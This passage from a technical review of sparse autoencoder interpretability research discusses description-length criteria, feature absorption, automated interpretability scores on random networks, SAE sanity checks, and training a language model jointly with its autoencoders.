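They also use description length to decide when an SAE should split features. Suppose concepts A and B each occur 10% of the time. An SAE can represent them with two features, one for each concept, or with three features for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average. If A and B are independent, as in the earlier two-concept example, it needs slightly more bits, 0.954 instead of 0.938. If B accompanies A half of the time, it needs 0.859 bits, which is less than 0.938, so the SAE should split the features by this criterion. For a person,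 the better choice depends on whether "A and B" is a meaningful concept.

### Feature absorption

Concepts often form hierarchies, in which a specific concept always implies a general one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows that training for sparsity then makes the feature for the general concept unreliable. Its main example is the word "short", which implies the general concept "starts with S".

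Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and "short" by a direction h, so the token "short" has the activation s + h. An SAE with one feature for each direction has to activate both features on that token. Another SAE could learn s + h as the direction for its "short" feature and turn off its "starts with S" feature on that token. It would still reconstruct the activation perfectly, but with only one active feature. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

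They prove that the sparsity loss falls steadily as more of the general direction moves into the specific feature. In their derivation, the loss for "short" drops from 2 to 1. If the decoder directions must have length 1, the merged feature needs an activation of 1.41, which is still less than 2.

Minimizing description length also favors the absorbed solution if we send the features independently. In a toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the general concept was present 25% of the time and the specific one 5%, always together with the general one. An SAE trained on this data learned the absorbed solution. The table gives the entropy of each way of sending the two features, treating each feature as on or off.

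| Code | General feature active | Specific feature active | Average number active | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 25% | 5% | 0.30 | 1.098 |
| Absorbed | 20% | 5% | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| Hierarchical | 25% | 5% | 0.30 | 0.992 |

Absorption saves 0.09 bits, or about 8%, but the general feature then misses a fifth of the cases it appears to represent. Someone who looked only at its strongest activations would see words that all start with S and have no reason to suspect that the feature misses others.

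The hierarchical code proposed by Ayonrinde and colleagues sends the specific feature only when the general one is active, which shortens the message without leaving gaps. But if we code the absorbed features by sending the general one first, and the specific one only when the general one is off, the message also takes exactly 0.992 bits. Both pairs of features distinguish the same three situations, so an ideal code needs the same number of bits for each. The preference for the reliable feature therefore comes from the hierarchy that the researcher builds into the SAE.

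Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. In one SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 detects words that start with S fairly well (its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, is 0.81 out of 1). But on "short", feature 1085 activates instead. Feature 1085 points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it activates about five times as strongly as feature 6510 normally would, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

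To test whether this affected the model's output, they turned off feature 1085 and measured how much less strongly the model predicted the correct first letter. The drop was far larger than for any other feature. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature before turning it off, the drop disappeared. The model therefore used first-letter information that the SAE had stored in its "short" feature.

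Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption. Description length discourages extreme width and sparsity, so using it to choose an SAE might reduce absorption compared with choosing the sparsest one. It is unlikely to eliminate absorption, because varying size and sparsity did not do so in these experiments. The measured rates are probably too low, since the test counts only cases where a single feature takes over completely.

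Chanin and colleagues suggest structured sparsity as one possible remedy, and Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, have since tried a form of it on image models. They group an SAE's directions into blocks that activate as a whole. This can shorten the description because it needs one index per block instead of one per direction. Suppose a concept uses three directions from a dictionary of 24,000, with 7 bits per value. Sending three separate features takes about 65 bits. If the dictionary consists of 8,000 blocks of three, sending one block takes about 34. But a concept that needs only one direction takes about 22 bits as a separate feature and still takes 34 as a block, so large blocks can be wasteful.

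On DINOv3, an image model, all three block methods from Fel and colleagues gave shorter descriptions than ordinary SAEs, and the recovered concepts typically had two to four dimensions. On artificial data with known concepts, the blocks captured 93% to 97% of each concept's variance, while features of an ordinary SAE captured about 53%. This is good evidence that the choice of code can matter more than dictionary size. However, these methods select blocks by overall strength, so the axes within a block can rotate freely, and a person has to interpret the whole block. The methods also weren't designed for pairs such as "short" and "starts with S", where one concept implies the other.

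### Automated scores and random networks

An SAE trained on a language model can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to check by hand. Researchers therefore often score interpretability automatically, as Bai and Ma did for neurons. One language model describes a feature, and another predicts the feature's activity from the description.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high interpretability scores show that a model has learned concepts. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights of about the same size as the trained ones. They scored 100 features from each SAE with fuzzing, a test in which a language model sees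 texts with marked tokens and judges whether the marks match the feature's description.

In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap was larger in small models than in large ones. As a further control, the team fed a trained model random vectors that changed every time a token appeared, and its features scored close to chance. The test can therefore detect meaningless features, but features from an untrained network can also pass it.

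A random network can pass because it still gives each token a consistent vector. One feature in an untrained model responded to the word "papers", and another to "trainers". These descriptions of the features are accurate, but the features only identify words in the input. Random layers may also preserve the sparse structure of their input. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by any weight matrix gives a sum of the same number of new directions, which an SAE may recover. Heap and colleagues found some support in toy models for this explanation and for the possibility that random layers make activations sparser. They do not know which explains their main result.

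They measured each feature's token entropy (how evenly its activity is spread over tokens) to see what the scores missed. Token entropy rose through the layers of the trained models but generally stayed lower in the random ones, which is a problem for treating low entropy as a sign of clear concepts. A feature that responds only to "papers" has zero token entropy, while one that responds equally to "growth", "progress", "improvement" and "development" has 2 bits, even though it represents a more abstract concept. *TopK Language Models* reported low token entropy as evidence of specialization, but an untrained network could do well on a similar measure. High token entropy isn't a sign of abstraction either, because the control with changing random vectors had consistently high values.

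Heap and colleagues allow that SAEs may find more in trained models than in random ones. Some features of the trained Pythia models had both high token entropy and good scores, which would fit abstract concepts. They also cite work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. A knight fork depends on the position of several pieces, so a network can't detect it from a single token. Scoring untrained versions of CRATE and GPT-2 would show how much of the difference Bai and Ma found between them comes from learned concepts.

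Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the trained language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version they froze the decoder directions at random values, and in another they froze the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, at random values. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They trained the SAEs on 500 million tokens, mainly using activations from Gemma-2-2B.

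| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding labeled concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Training can still change what a feature represents in the soft-frozen version, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that starting point. Even so, the small differences in scores make it hard to use them as evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

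Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, using the correct dictionary size and target sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, each SAE explained about 71% of the variance. The best one recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, and almost all the features those three recovered were common ones.

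The simple formula for description length also can't identify the best of these four SAEs. With 20 active features, a dictionary of 3,200 and 7 bits per value, it gives them all the same length, 373 bits, although one found 43% of the features and the others found fewer than 10%. A calculation based on each feature's entropy might separate them, but nobody appears to have tested whether it would favor the SAE that found 43%.

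SAEs can still help suggest concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they work best when researchers don't know in advance what to look for, for example when asking which properties of a headline predict clicks. For known concepts, simpler methods often do better. On 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE features did not outperform ones trained directly on the model's activations. A researcher testing an entropy penalty could therefore use classifiers trained on activations for labeled concepts such as tense, and SAEs to look for concepts nobody had thought to label.

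### Training a model to suit its autoencoders

Researchers can also train the language model so that an SAE fits it better, instead of choosing an SAE to fit the model. The model's activations should then be easier to reconstruct from a few features, which would also shorten their description. This method is again a training penalty, with the SAE's loss in place of an entropy estimate.

An informal experiment tested this with a very small GPT-2-style model (four layers, width 64) that predicts Shakespeare's works one character at a time. The experimenters placed SAEs before and after each transformer block and trained them together with the model, aiming for about 10 active features in each SAE. They added the SAEs' reconstruction and sparsity losses to the prediction loss, so the model also learned to reduce them.

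A model could reduce the reconstruction loss by shrinking its activations. To discourage this, the experimenters divided that loss by the length of the activation vectors. If the loss is the usual squared error, this removes only part of the incentive, because halving the activations cuts the squared error to a quarter but the length only to half, so the error divided by the length still falls by half.

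Their evaluation avoids this problem. After training, they discarded the original SAEs and trained new ones on the finished model and on a model trained the ordinary way. They then replaced each model's activations with the SAE reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. Smaller activations give a model no automatic advantage on this test, and using new SAEs shows that the model's own weights had changed.

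Averaged over ten pairs of models, reconstructions with about 50 active features did less damage at every layer of the jointly trained model. The improvement was reliable at most layers but not at the third, where joint training sometimes made the SAEs worse. Replacing the activations at all layers at once also did less damage.

The penalty did not appear to hurt prediction. The jointly trained models reached a slightly lower loss than the ordinary ones, perhaps because the penalty reduced overfitting. They were trained on Shakespeare's works, a small data set, for several passes, so this benefit may not carry over to large models that are trained on most of their text only once. The experimenters chose penalty weights large enough to make the effect easy to see, and they warn that weights that are too large harm prediction.

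This is a more careful test of whether a penalty makes activations easier to decompose than most experiments with entropy penalties, but it doesn't measure whether people understand the features. The experimenters assume that better SAE results mean better interpretability. They acknowledge that this may be false, since a model could combine several concepts into one SAE feature. They saw no sign of this while working with the features but report no systematic check.

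Absorption suggests how this could happen. An ordinary model may represent "short" as s + h because it uses both parts. A model trained with the SAE penalty could lower its loss by giving "short" a single new direction without s, as long as later layers could still compute the word's first letter. The activations would then be easier to reconstruct, but "starts with S" would no longer have a consistent direction, and even a perfect SAE couldn't recover one. A researcher could check for this in both models by training a classifier for the general concept on some words and testing it on others.

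Joint training also requires running a set of SAEs throughout the language model's training, which the experimenters consider impractical unless decomposing the model is the main goal. They suggest GPT-2 Small as the next test, possibly by fine-tuning an existing model.
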